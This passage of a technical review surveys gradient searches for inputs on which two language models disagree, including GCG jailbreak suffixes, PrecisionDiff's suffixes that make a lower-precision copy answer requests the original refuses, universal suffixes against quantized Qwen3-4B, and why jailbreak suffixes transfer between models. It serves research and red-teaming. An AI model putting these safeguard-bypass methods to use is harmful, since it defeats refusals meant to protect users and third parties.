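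| Swap | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | Reference says "yes" | Target says "no" | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token to "honestly" | −0.80 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.34 |
| Second token to "briefly" | −0.40 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| First token to "Tuesday" | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| Second token to a semicolon | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 1.37 |

The gradient ranks "honestly" first, with a predicted change in loss of −0.80, but the exact loss falls by only 0.09. Suppose −0.10 of the predicted change came from the reference model and −0.70 from the target. The target's part of the loss actually fell by 0.37, while the reference model's part rose by 0.29, so the prediction for the reference model had the wrong sign.

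The search keeps "briefly", which lowers the loss by 0.35. The reference model now outputs "yes" and the target outputs "no", so the search has succeeded. If it had scored candidates on the target alone, it would have chosen "Tuesday", and both models would have output "no".

### When the two models read text differently

Two models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. One model may treat "notebook" as a single token while the other splits it into "note" and "book". Their gradients then have different lengths and entries that refer to different tokens, so the search cannot add them.

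The simplest solution is to take the gradient from one model, convert each candidate to ordinary text, and retokenize that text for the other model. The search can also use the second model's gradient if a table matches the two vocabularies. *DriftScope* uses a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that maps each token to its closest counterpart in the other vocabulary. This makes the gradient less accurate because some tokens have no good counterpart, but exact scoring can catch the resulting mistakes. Another option is to search over whole words common to both models.

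Comparing the models' outputs with a KL divergence between next-token distributions requires a shared vocabulary. Without one, the search can compare the total log-probability that each model gives to a complete answer. Averaging over tokens would make the result depend on how each model tokenizes the answer. If both models give "notebook" a total log-probability of −2, the average is −2 for a model that uses one token and −1 for a model that uses two.

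Chat templates cause a related problem because they put special markers around the user's message, and the number and form of these markers differ between models. Each model should receive the message in its own template, so the same editable token may be at position 30 in one model and position 45 in the other. The search therefore has to match gradients by token instead of by position. The templates may also cause some of the disagreement. Running one of the models with both templates, if it can handle both, shows how large this effect is.

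The search also should not insert special markers, because a chat interface may not let a user enter them. Some of the strings that Christian and colleagues found contain the marker for the start of a text, which is harmless when studying a reward model.

### Text that changes when a model reads it back

GCG edits a list of tokens, but a user enters text. If the search places "note" directly before "book", the text reads "notebook", and the tokenizer may encode it as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the search scored, and the disagreement may disappear.

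The usual safeguard is to decode each candidate into text, encode it again, and discard it if the tokens have changed. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG does this unless every candidate in the batch would fail, in which case it keeps them all. A run can therefore still end on a prompt whose tokens change when it is decoded and encoded again. The final test should start from the text for this reason, as the final test for an image should start from the saved file.

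GCG also never changes the number of tokens, so the user has to choose the length in advance. Christian and colleagues found that the original algorithm tends to get stuck in loops on sequences of two to five tokens, and they had to modify it.

### A low loss is not yet an answer

The loss on a target text is teacher-forced, meaning that at each position the model receives the target's earlier tokens, even if it would never have written them. In normal use the model continues from its own output, so one unlikely token at the start of the target can keep the model from producing any of it.

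Suppose a target text has four tokens. On one prompt the model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and on another it gives each of them 0.70. The average loss is 0.31 on the first prompt and 0.36 on the second, so the search selects the first. But if some other opening token has a probability of 0.40 on the first prompt, a model that always picks the most probable token won't begin the target text there, although it will write the whole text on the second prompt. The success test should therefore let both models generate their own responses, with several samples if they normally choose tokens at random.

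The wording of the target also affects what the search finds. Zou and colleagues warn that if the target is only the first token, the search may find a prompt that replaces the original question with a request the model will accept. They instead used a target that repeats the request. For the tomato question, "Yes, a tomato is a vegetable" is a safer target than "Yes", because the model is unlikely to write the full sentence if the prompt has changed the subject.

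### Unreadable prompts

GCG doesn't optimize for readability, so the text it produces is usually unreadable. The prompts that Melamed and colleagues found, for example, mix word fragments from several languages.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), Melamed, McCabe and Huang later examined what such prompts contain. They optimized prompts on 17 open models and a small model trained on children's stories, then removed one token at a time and used KL divergence to measure how much the answers changed. One token usually mattered far more than the rest. In one prompt, removing the final full stop gave a KL divergence of 16.2, while removing the next most important token gave 2.8. Ordinary prompts showed a similar pattern, but the optimized ones relied more on tokens rare in the training data.

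The same test can simplify a prompt on which two models disagree. One removes each token in turn, measures the divergence again, and deletes the tokens whose removal doesn't change it. The shorter prompt gives a better idea of what causes the disagreement.

A fluency penalty discourages unreadable text during the search:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L - \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

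The second term is large when a language model assigns low probability to the prompt's $n$ tokens, and $\mu$ sets its weight. If the reference model supplies these probabilities, they require almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them when it processes the prompt. The search adds this term's gradient to the sum that it uses to choose the top-$k$ lists.

Making prompts more readable can make the search less effective. Melamed and colleagues compared several versions of their search on 100 prompts. The version without a fluency penalty matched the original prompt's behaviour better on 70% of them. Limiting the vocabulary to common English tokens helped slightly, giving a better match on 56% of prompts. The starting point mattered more, as starting from a readable prompt suggested by GPT-4 beat an arbitrary start on 90% of prompts. For a divergence search, these results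 suggest starting from a real question and limiting the vocabulary before trying a fluency penalty.

In another approach, Akar used a second language model to rewrite the unreadable text as fluent text partway through the run, then continued the search from the rewritten text. In a divergence search, this rewrite could remove the disagreement between the two models, so both would have to score the new text.

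### Continuous relaxations

Other methods let the search pass through points between tokens and return to real tokens later. PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position. At every step it rounds the vectors to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded vectors. GBDA learns a probability for every token at each position. It adds random noise to the token scores and passes them through a softmax (the Gumbel-softmax trick), which produces a mixture that is close to a single token but still has a gradient.

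In Zou and colleagues' tests, neither method made either chat model reproduce any of the target texts exactly, even with the best result from 16 random starts per text.

Without the final rounding, the result is a soft prompt, a list of vectors that need not match any tokens. Akar uses soft prompts to estimate how well a search could do if it didn't have to produce text. Soft prompts are awkward to use with two different models, because each model has its own embedding matrix and a vector from one isn't meaningful in the other. A mixture of tokens avoids this problem if the models share a vocabulary, since each model can apply the mixture to its own embeddings.

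*DriftScope*, which compares two versions of an image generator, shows that a relaxation can also produce readable words. It uses a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences such as "A photo of a ...". The search adjusts a few soft vectors placed before the sentence, and Gumbel-softmax turns the model's predictions into a nearly definite word. The gradient passes back through both image generators. *DriftScope* ran this search 500 times for each pair, using 100 starts for each of five sentences, and kept the five most frequent words.

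When one version had learned to draw a particular dog, the words found for one base model included "bible" and "dragon". To check the words, the study measured the similarity between the two versions' pictures, where 1 means identical. For one method of removing a concept from a generator, similarity was 0.88 for words found by maximizing the divergence and 0.96 for words found by minimizing it. For the base model that gave "bible" and "dragon", it was 0.81 for both sets of words. A large difference inside the models therefore did not reliably mean a large difference in the pictures.

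### Controversial sentence pairs

Before GCG, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) searched without gradients for sentences on which two language models disagree. Their paper, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, extended controversial stimuli from images to text. They compared nine models, from simple tables of word frequencies to GPT-2, by the probability each gives to an eight-word sentence.

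The search starts from a natural sentence $n$ and looks for a sentence $s$ that solves

$$\min_s \; \log p_{\text{reject}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p_{\text{accept}}(s) \ge \log p_{\text{accept}}(n)$$

One model has to assign the new sentence a lower probability than the original, while the other has to assign it a probability at least as high. Swapping the models' roles gives a second new sentence, and the models disagree about which of the two new sentences is more likely. For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was less probable than the original under GPT-2 but not under another model, ELECTRA.

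All nine models could score any sentence made from a shared list of 29,157 words, which avoided the tokenizer problem. The search looked for the best replacement word at one position at a time. For fast models, it tried every word on the list. GPT-2 was slower, so the search tried only words to which GPT-2 assigned a reasonably high probability given the preceding ones. For models such as BERT, which use context from both directions, it used a simple regression to predict which words were worth testing. Like the gradient in GCG, these shortcuts narrow down the candidates with little computation before exact scoring.

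The constraint is also useful in GCG. A search can discard every candidate on which the reference model's loss exceeds a limit, then keep the remaining candidate with the lowest loss on the target. This replaces the choice of a weight $\lambda$.

Golan and colleagues asked 100 people which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. On random pairs of natural sentences, the nine models predicted the answers about equally well. On the synthetic pairs, the three weakest models did much worse than chance, and only GPT-2's predictions were not significantly worse than predictions based on other people's answers. But when people compared a synthetic sentence with the natural one it came from, they mostly chose the natural one, even where GPT-2 rated the synthetic one at least as likely. The sentences were short and the models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current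 chat models.

### Almost nobody has maximized a general divergence

Very little published work searches for inputs that maximize a general divergence between two language models' answers. Most related searches either specify the behaviour in advance or study a different kind of model. *Distribution Prompting* (2025), for instance, minimizes the KL divergence between one model's next-token probabilities and a chosen distribution.

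| Work | Models | What the search looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One or more language models | The same chosen text from every model |
| Chen and colleagues | Two language models | A chosen letter from only one of them |
| Wang and colleagues | One language model at two precisions | A different chosen text at each precision |
| Melamed and colleagues | One language model | A small KL between the answers to two prompts |
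| *Distribution Prompting* | One language model | A small KL from a chosen distribution |
| Golan and colleagues | Two language models | A sentence that only one model finds less probable |
| *DriftScope* | Two image generators | A large difference between attention maps |

Golan and colleagues came closest, because they didn't have to specify in advance how the models should disagree. But they compared the probabilities the models assigned to a sentence, not the models' answers to it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* measured the KL divergence between two models' answers, but only on ordinary prompts.

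Christian and colleagues replaced GCG's target text with a reward score, and a search could use the JS divergence or the L1 distance between centred logits in the same way, but there is no evidence yet about what it would find. It might reveal a change in behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, or it might end in strings of rare tokens on which almost any two models disagree, because training gave neither of them much reason to respond in a particular way. Distinguishing these outcomes would require running the search on a control pair of models with the same loss and budget.

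## One language model at two numerical precisions

A control is easiest to arrange when the two models have the same weights and differ only in numerical precision, the format a computer uses to store and calculate with numbers. These pairs also matter in practice because developers may test a model in one format and run it in another that is faster or takes less memory.

### How rounding changes an answer

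The BF16 and FP16 formats both use 16 bits per number. BF16 has 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP16 has 5 for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. Neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are therefore 1/128 apart in BF16 and 1/1,024 in FP16.

INT8 and INT4 store each number as an integer of 8 or 4 bits. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, give the usual rule:

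$$x_{\text{int}} = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s) + z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$$

Here $s$ is the step size and $z$ is an integer offset. The clamp keeps the result within the available range, such as −8 to 7 in INT4. With $s = 0.1$ and $z = 0$, a weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 2, which converts back to 0.2. A weight of 0.95 is out of range, so it is clamped to 7, which converts back to 0.7.

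Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back to 1.

Such errors change a model's text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition. Suppose one format gives logits $u$, with token $a$ on top, and the other gives $u + \delta$. The top token changes if and only if some other token $b$ satisfies

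$$\delta_b - \delta_a > u_a - u_b$$

For example, if the top two logits are 5.00 and 4.98, errors of −0.01 and +0.02 reverse their order. The same errors would not reverse the order if the logits were 1 apart.

On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the typical difference between a logit in BF16 and in FP16 was about 0.026. The model generated different text in the two formats on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed. Each copy of the model then continues from its own text, so one changed token can lead to a very different answer.

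Du and colleagues compared six models in BF16 and FP16 and found that, without any search, the text differed on 49 to 100% of ordinary prompts. A divergence search that counted any difference in wording as a success would therefore often succeed before its first step. It should test for a difference in behaviour instead, which is much rarer. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote code in both formats, only 26.2% of the answers matched token for token, but 97.6% gave the same result when run. But on 19 of 100 mathematics problems, the same model was right in only one format, BF16 for 9 and FP16 for 10, so its overall accuracy differed by just one percentage point.

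### Identical copies as a control

As a control, Wang and colleagues loaded two copies of a model at the same precision. Their outputs were identical bit for bit, so no search could find an input on which they disagree. Any disagreement that appears when only the precision changes must therefore come from precision. Du and colleagues likewise found that repeated runs in one format always matched, and that all disagreement disappeared when both sides ran in FP32, a 32-bit format.

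This works only if the hardware and software settings stay the same. Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (how many requests the model processes together). One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups in BF16, compared with zero in FP32.

Servers can add another difference by reusing stored results for text that several requests share. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), repeated runs matched in every token and probability with this reuse off. With it on, 8.8% to 77.5% of multi-step tasks went differently on a second run, depending on the configuration.

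A control pair of identical copies cannot show how easily the search would find disagreements between two copies with a harmless difference. A stricter control would run the same search on two BF16 copies with different batch sizes. If it found disagreements about as often as it does between BF16 and FP16, the disagreements between formats would reflect a general sensitivity to rounding rather than a particular risk of changing formats. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

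### PrecisionDiff

Wang and colleagues published their testing tool, PrecisionDiff, in April 2026. It uses GCG to search for a suffix, a string of tokens that follows the user's request. The reference model and the target model have the same weights at different precisions. The search minimizes the paired-targets loss described earlier to find a suffix that makes each model produce a different chosen text. The experiments used requests that a safety-trained model should decline. The chosen text was a refusal for the reference model and the start of an answer for the target model.

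PrecisionDiff adds momentum to GCG. It keeps a running average of the summed token gradients $G_t$ and draws its lists of replacement tokens from that average:

$$v_t = \mu\, v_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\, G_t$$

If $\mu$ is 0.9 (an illustrative value), the newest gradient has a weight of 10%, and the previous two have weights of 9% and 8.1%. This averaging damps parts of the gradient that reverse from step to step, but it also includes gradients computed for earlier versions of the suffix.

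After every step, both copies generate a response to the request, always choosing the most probable token. The tool records a success if the target answers the request while the reference still refuses. Wang and colleagues tested 50 requests per model, with up to 500 steps per request and 512 candidates per step. The table gives the share of requests with a success and the average number of steps to the first success.

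| Pair of formats | Average | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 against FP16 | 84.0% (63.2) | 94% (48.9) | 96% (75.2) | 68% (44.7) | 78% (83.8) |
| BF16 against INT16 | 83.4% (49.0) | 91.5% (14.8) | 94% (79.1) | 64% (24.0) | 84% (78.2) |
| INT16 against INT8 | 99.5% (20.7) | 100% (10.8) | 100% (39.5) | 98% (9.3) | 100% (23.2) |

INT16 and INT8 were the easiest pair to separate, probably because INT8 rounds much more coarsely. With a limit of 200 steps, Wang and colleagues also searched for suffixes that made the BF16 copy answer while the FP16 copy refused. This was harder than the reverse on three of the four models (on Mistral, success fell from 92% to 72%) but slightly easier on Llama-2. The researchers suggest that most models learn to refuse while training in BF16, so their refusals are most robust in that format.

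These rates count a request as a success if the copies disagree at any step, which gives the search up to 500 chances. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. If each of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$, which is about 60% when $p = 1\%$ and $K = 90$. Successive steps of a search are not independent, but any rival method should still get the same number of checks. More checks also make a false success more likely if an automatic judge makes occasional mistakes.

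Wang and colleagues also compared the two copies layer by layer. The difference grew most sharply at the input, in the first attention layers and around the output layer, and they suggest running those parts at higher precision. They did not test this, and a related experiment suggests that raising the precision of more layers may not always help. Du and colleagues recomputed only the output layer in FP32, and only when the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other. For TinyLlama on mathematics problems, this raised exact agreement between BF16 and FP16 from 41% to 63%. When they extended the FP32 computation to earlier layers, agreement fell to 44%.

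### What one success costs

Wang and colleagues compared the joint search with methods that do not use both models' gradients. Each method had a limit of 200 steps on the same 50 requests, with BF16 as the reference and FP16 as the target.

| Method | Success on Vicuna | Steps to success | Success on Llama-2 | Steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 19.0 | 0% | – |
| Fuzzing (random edits guided by feedback) | 8% | 84.0 | 0% | – |
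| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 12.3 | 0% | – |
| GCG on the FP16 copy alone | 50% | 59.0 | 8% | 94.3 |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 45.0 | 68% | 19.4 |

Running GCG on one copy finds a disagreement only if the other copy happens to keep refusing. PGD had the same problem in the image experiments of Hao and colleagues. PrecisionDiff differs from the GCG baseline in both its loss and its momentum, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

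The Vicuna figures also suggest that results vary between runs. PrecisionDiff succeeded on 36 requests with a limit of 200 steps and on 47 with a limit of 500. If the longer runs had continued the shorter ones, the 11 extra successes would all have come after step 200. But the reported averages would then put them at about step 62, so the two sets of runs must have been separate.

One step of PrecisionDiff took 9.97 seconds on two GPUs, and one step of GCG took 5.31 seconds on one. Wang and colleagues multiply these times by the steps to success on Vicuna, which gives 449 seconds for PrecisionDiff and 313 for GCG. This leaves out the requests on which the search failed, each of which used all 200 steps. If a share $s$ of requests succeed after $n$ steps on average, and a step takes $t$ seconds, the time per success is

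$$t\left(n + \frac{1-s}{s} \times 200\right)$$

For PrecisionDiff on Vicuna, this is $9.97 \times (45 + 77.8)$, or about 1,220 seconds.

| | Steps per success | Seconds per success | GPU-seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 259 | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| Vicuna, PrecisionDiff | 123 | 1,220 | 2,450 |
| Llama-2, GCG | 2,394 | 12,700 | 12,700 |
| Llama-2, PrecisionDiff | 114 | 1,130 | 2,260 |

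On Vicuna, PrecisionDiff is slightly faster than GCG alone but uses nearly twice as much GPU time. On Llama-2, it is about 11 times faster and uses less than a fifth of the GPU time, because GCG alone rarely succeeds on that model.

These estimates assume that each run stops at its first success, although the published algorithm continues. They also apply timings from Guanaco-7B, with 256 candidates per step, to other models. The GCG timing leaves out running the BF16 copy, which is necessary to confirm a disagreement. PrecisionDiff could probably be faster, since it ran its two copies in turn and left one GPU idle. If the copies ran at the same time, a success on Vicuna might take about 650 seconds.

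### One suffix for many requests

PrecisionDiff finds a separate suffix for each request. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, looked for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They compared Qwen3-4B in BF16 with a copy whose weights they had quantized to INT4.

Their loss uses one text per request, the start of an answer. For a request $r$, let $\ell_f(r)$ and $\ell_g(r)$ be the cross-entropy of that text under the BF16 and INT4 models. The search minimizes a hinge loss:

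$$\sum_r \Big( \max\{0,\; \ell_g(r) - 0.5\} \;+\; \lambda \max\{0,\; 2 - \ell_f(r)\} \Big)$$

The first term pushes the INT4 model towards the text until its cross-entropy falls to 0.5, and the second pushes the BF16 model away from the text until its cross-entropy reaches 2. If the cross-entropies are averages per token, these margins correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.14.

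A request that meets both margins adds nothing to the loss or its gradient, so the search can concentrate on the others. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, three requests with $(\ell_g, \ell_f)$ equal to (0.4, 2.3), (0.9, 2.1) and (0.3, 1.2) contribute 0, 0.4 and 0.8 to the loss. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so without the upper margin the search could keep lowering its loss by making an already improbable text even less probable under BF16.

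For two identical models, this loss is at least 1.5 per request. When both terms are active and $\lambda = 1$, its gradient is $\nabla \ell_g - \nabla \ell_f$.

Agnihotri and colleagues could not compute gradients through the INT4 model because the software that runs its integer arithmetic does not support them. They built a stand-in by rounding the weights to 4 bits and converting them back to BF16, then checked that the resulting weights exactly matched the INT4 model's weights after the same conversion.

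Ordinary backpropagation works on this stand-in, even though rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The rounded weights are constants during the search, and the gradient only has to pass through the calculations that use them. If a model also rounds its activations, the intermediate results that depend on the input, the gradient has to pass through the rounding itself. The usual solution is to ignore the rounding on the backward pass, as Hao and colleagues did with images. Song and colleagues describe this method, the straight-through estimator, which also blocks the gradient for values outside the permitted range:

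$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \begin{cases} \partial L / \partial \hat{x} & \text{if } x \text{ is within the range} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A stand-in with the quantized model's weights still does its arithmetic differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reusing stored results changed 37.4% of tasks on a 16-bit model and 82.5% on its 4-bit version. When the same 4-bit weights ran through the 16-bit software, the rate was not detectably different from the 16-bit model's. Some of a quantized model's behaviour can therefore come from its arithmetic and be absent from the stand-in. Agnihotri and colleagues accordingly used the real INT4 model for all their final tests.

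The search optimized a 20-token suffix on 24 requests. It began with one request and added another whenever the loss per request fell below 0.5, or after 25 steps at the latest. The full 500-step run took three hours on four GPUs. The researchers then tried the suffix on 426 requests the search had not used, and scored the answers with two judges. The model judge is a language model trained to decide whether an answer fulfils the request. The phrase-matching judge counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success.

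| Share of held-out requests answered | Model judge, no suffix | Model judge, with suffix | Phrase matching, no suffix | Phrase matching, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 35.92% | 32.63% | 38.26% | 44.60% |
| INT4 | 44.13% | 46.24% | 46.24% | 80.05% |
| Gap in points | 8.22 | 13.62 | 7.98 | 35.45 |

The suffix widened the gap by only 5.4 points according to the model judge, and most of that came from BF16 refusing more often. The study used one model family and gives no confidence intervals. If the four rates were independent, the standard error of the 5.4-point change would be about 4.7 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller because all four rates come from the same requests, but the change could still be partly noise.

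The gap measured by phrase matching widened by 27.5 points, far too much to be noise of this kind. The suffix had become a loosely meaningful instruction to use a particular output format. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of INT4 answers that opened by agreeing rose from 2 to 37, and 41 answers followed the format. The number of BF16 answers that opened with a refusal rose from 14 to 33. The suffix therefore made the two copies behave differently, but the loss had rewarded only an agreeable opening, and the INT4 copy often agreed to help and then wrote little that fulfilled the request.

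### How much depends on the judge

Phrase matching also gives much higher success rates for ordinary GCG on a single model. Nguyen and colleagues scored GCG's results on 50 requests in three ways, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared phrase matching with judging by GPT-4o.

| Study and model | Phrase matching | Judges that assess the content |
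|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 34% | 4% (classifier), 18% (language model) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 90% | 36% (classifier), 34% (language model) |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% (language model) |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% (language model) |

PrecisionDiff also computes its success rates by matching phrases in the first sentence of each answer. The rates measure how often one copy refused and the other did not. This is a real difference in behaviour, but the share of cases in which the other copy gave a useful answer could be much lower.

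Judges that read the content are not a reliable standard either. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the verdicts of several judges with human labels on 596 answers. Three general chat models identified only between 6 and 65% of the answers that people labelled as successes. A purpose-built classifier identified 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, judges often did little better than chance on answers produced by attacks.

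A judge that misses successes also shrinks the measured gap between two models. Suppose one copy actually complies with 40% of requests and the other with 60%. If the judge detects half the successes and has no false positives, the measured rates are 20% and 30%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. The 13.62-point gap on Qwen3-4B could therefore be too low, while the 35.45 points overstate how often the INT4 copy complied.

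### Why the two studies found such different effects

The judge explains only part of the contrast. Even when measured by phrase matching, the gap on Qwen3-4B was 35 points, while PrecisionDiff's average success rate ranged from 83.4% to 99.5%, depending on the pair of formats.

A more important reason is probably that PrecisionDiff tailors each suffix to one request. It can adjust the suffix until the model is almost equally likely to give either answer to that request, so a small rounding difference decides the outcome. The same suffix may leave another request far from a tie. A shared suffix has to affect the two copies differently on many requests, which requires a more systematic difference between them.

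The training results on Qwen3-4B fit this explanation. On the 24 requests used in the search, the model judge's gap went from −4.17 points without the suffix to 25 with it. The INT4 copy had answered one fewer request than BF16, and with the suffix it answered six more. Much of that effect disappeared on new requests. In work on single models, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) optimized 1,200 suffixes for one request each and also found that they varied widely in how many other requests they worked on.

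The two studies also used different models, formats, losses and measures of success, and nobody has yet run both kinds of search on the same pair with the same judge. PrecisionDiff counts requests on which the copies disagree in the intended direction at any step. The Qwen3-4B study fixes the suffix and subtracts one copy's overall rate from the other's, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel. If the INT4 copy alone answered 30 of 100 requests and the BF16 copy alone answered another 20, the gap would be 10 points, although the copies disagreed on 50.

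## Whether a found input works on other models

An input that separates two models may have no effect on a third, and it may stop working when a developer updates one of the original two. Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Does an input optimized against one model also move the other model of the pair? If so, their answers tend to change together, and a disagreement is harder to find.
- Does a disagreement persist after someone compresses one of the models or fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data)?
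- Does a third model, which the search never used, give the same unusual answer?

### Why attacks transfer

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) mentions an explanation from earlier work on images, which is that different networks learn to rely on the same fragile features. These are patterns that help predict the right answer but that a small, tailored change can overturn. An attack that exploits such a pattern in one network then works on others that use it.

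This explains why changes to an input transfer, but changes inside a network usually do not. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that give the same output for every input but whose internal representations differ by a rotation. Any change to the input affects both equally. Now suppose an attacker changes the internal representation instead. Let $w$ be the direction in which the first network reads its output from $H$ internal numbers, and let $Q$ be the rotation. The internal change that most affects the first network then has this fraction of its effect on the second:

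$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

For a random rotation, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With $H = 4{,}096$ internal numbers, that is about 1.2%.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but experiments gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, then looked for one perturbation that would make 20 images of one class look like another class. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the search, but perturbations of an internal layer worked much less well on them.

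Like internal changes, soft prompts, which replace tokens with freely adjustable vectors, rarely worked on independently developed language models but regularly worked across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model at different stages of fine-tuning. For the same text, the cosine similarity between two versions' internal representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Soft prompts may therefore be practical for comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy.

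### How aligned gradients hide a disagreement

Suppose $f$ and $g$ each compute one score for the correct answer. The cosine of the angle between their input gradients measures how well the gradients align:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x g}{\lVert \nabla_x f \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_x g \rVert}$$

An attack on $g$ alone moves the input a short distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers $g$ fastest. To first order, $g$ falls by $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x g \rVert$ and $f$ falls by $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x f \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients have the same length, $f$ falls $\cos\theta$ times as much as $g$, so the gap between them grows by only $1 - \cos\theta$ times the drop in $g$.

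A divergence search follows $\nabla_x f - \nabla_x g$ instead. Over the same distance, the gap grows by $\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, half from $f$ rising and half from $g$ falling. The table gives the changes for a step of the length that would lower $g$ by 1 if taken along $-\nabla_x g$.

| Cosine | Gap after attacking $g$ alone | Gap after following the difference | Fall in $g$ when following the difference |
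|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.6. If it were 0.98, attacking $g$ alone would barely separate the models, because 98% of the change would transfer to $f$. The loss therefore needs a term that keeps the reference model's output from changing, which cancels most of what the two gradients share.

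The last column shows how many times as far the joint search has to move to lower $g$ by the same amount. At a cosine of 0.98, it has to move ten times as far, so it may reach the perturbation bound before $g$'s answer changes. PGD's sign steps and the curvature of real networks change the exact numbers.

Experimental evidence suggests that gradient alignment affects whether an input works on other models. Operiano, Pora and colleagues (*Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, 2021) trained image classifiers with an extra penalty, the average cosine between their loss gradients and those of a fixed reference network, which rewards gradients that point in opposite directions. The resulting classifiers were much better at resisting adversarial images made on the reference network, with similar accuracy on ordinary images. The penalty worked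 far better when the researchers also searched for a new architecture than when they kept the reference network's, so alignment depends partly on how a network is built.

### When optimized text transfers between language models

Results for text vary widely, even within one experiment. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimize a text suffix on two vision-language models at a time, then tested it without images on 14 others. A single suffix could work on every test request for one held-out model and on none for another. Suffixes seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

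Transfer can also be much more common in one direction than the other. For each of four small models, Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests that a safety-trained model should decline. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, whose refusals are harder to bypass, often worked on Qwen 2.5, but suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama.

To find out what predicts transfer, the researchers compared a model's average internal activity on requests it should decline with its average on harmless ones. The difference gives a direction associated with refusal. Suffixes that pushed the activity further against this direction were more likely to work on other requests and to transfer from Llama to Qwen. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted little. When the researchers rewarded this push during the search on Llama 3.2, the share of request-suffix pairs that worked rose from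 1.4% to 2.1%, which suggests that the push helps cause transfer.

Inputs also tend to transfer better between models with similar internal representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured similarity by giving two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checking whether the same prompts were close together in both models' internal representations. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones.

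Angell and colleagues then trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to harmless instructions. In one of three pairs, their representational similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, prompts that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, including new suffixes that GCG had optimized on the student. Imitation changes a model's wording and behaviour as well as its representations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of representational similarity, but it helps explain why Hao and colleagues' surrogates worked as substitutes for an original classifier.

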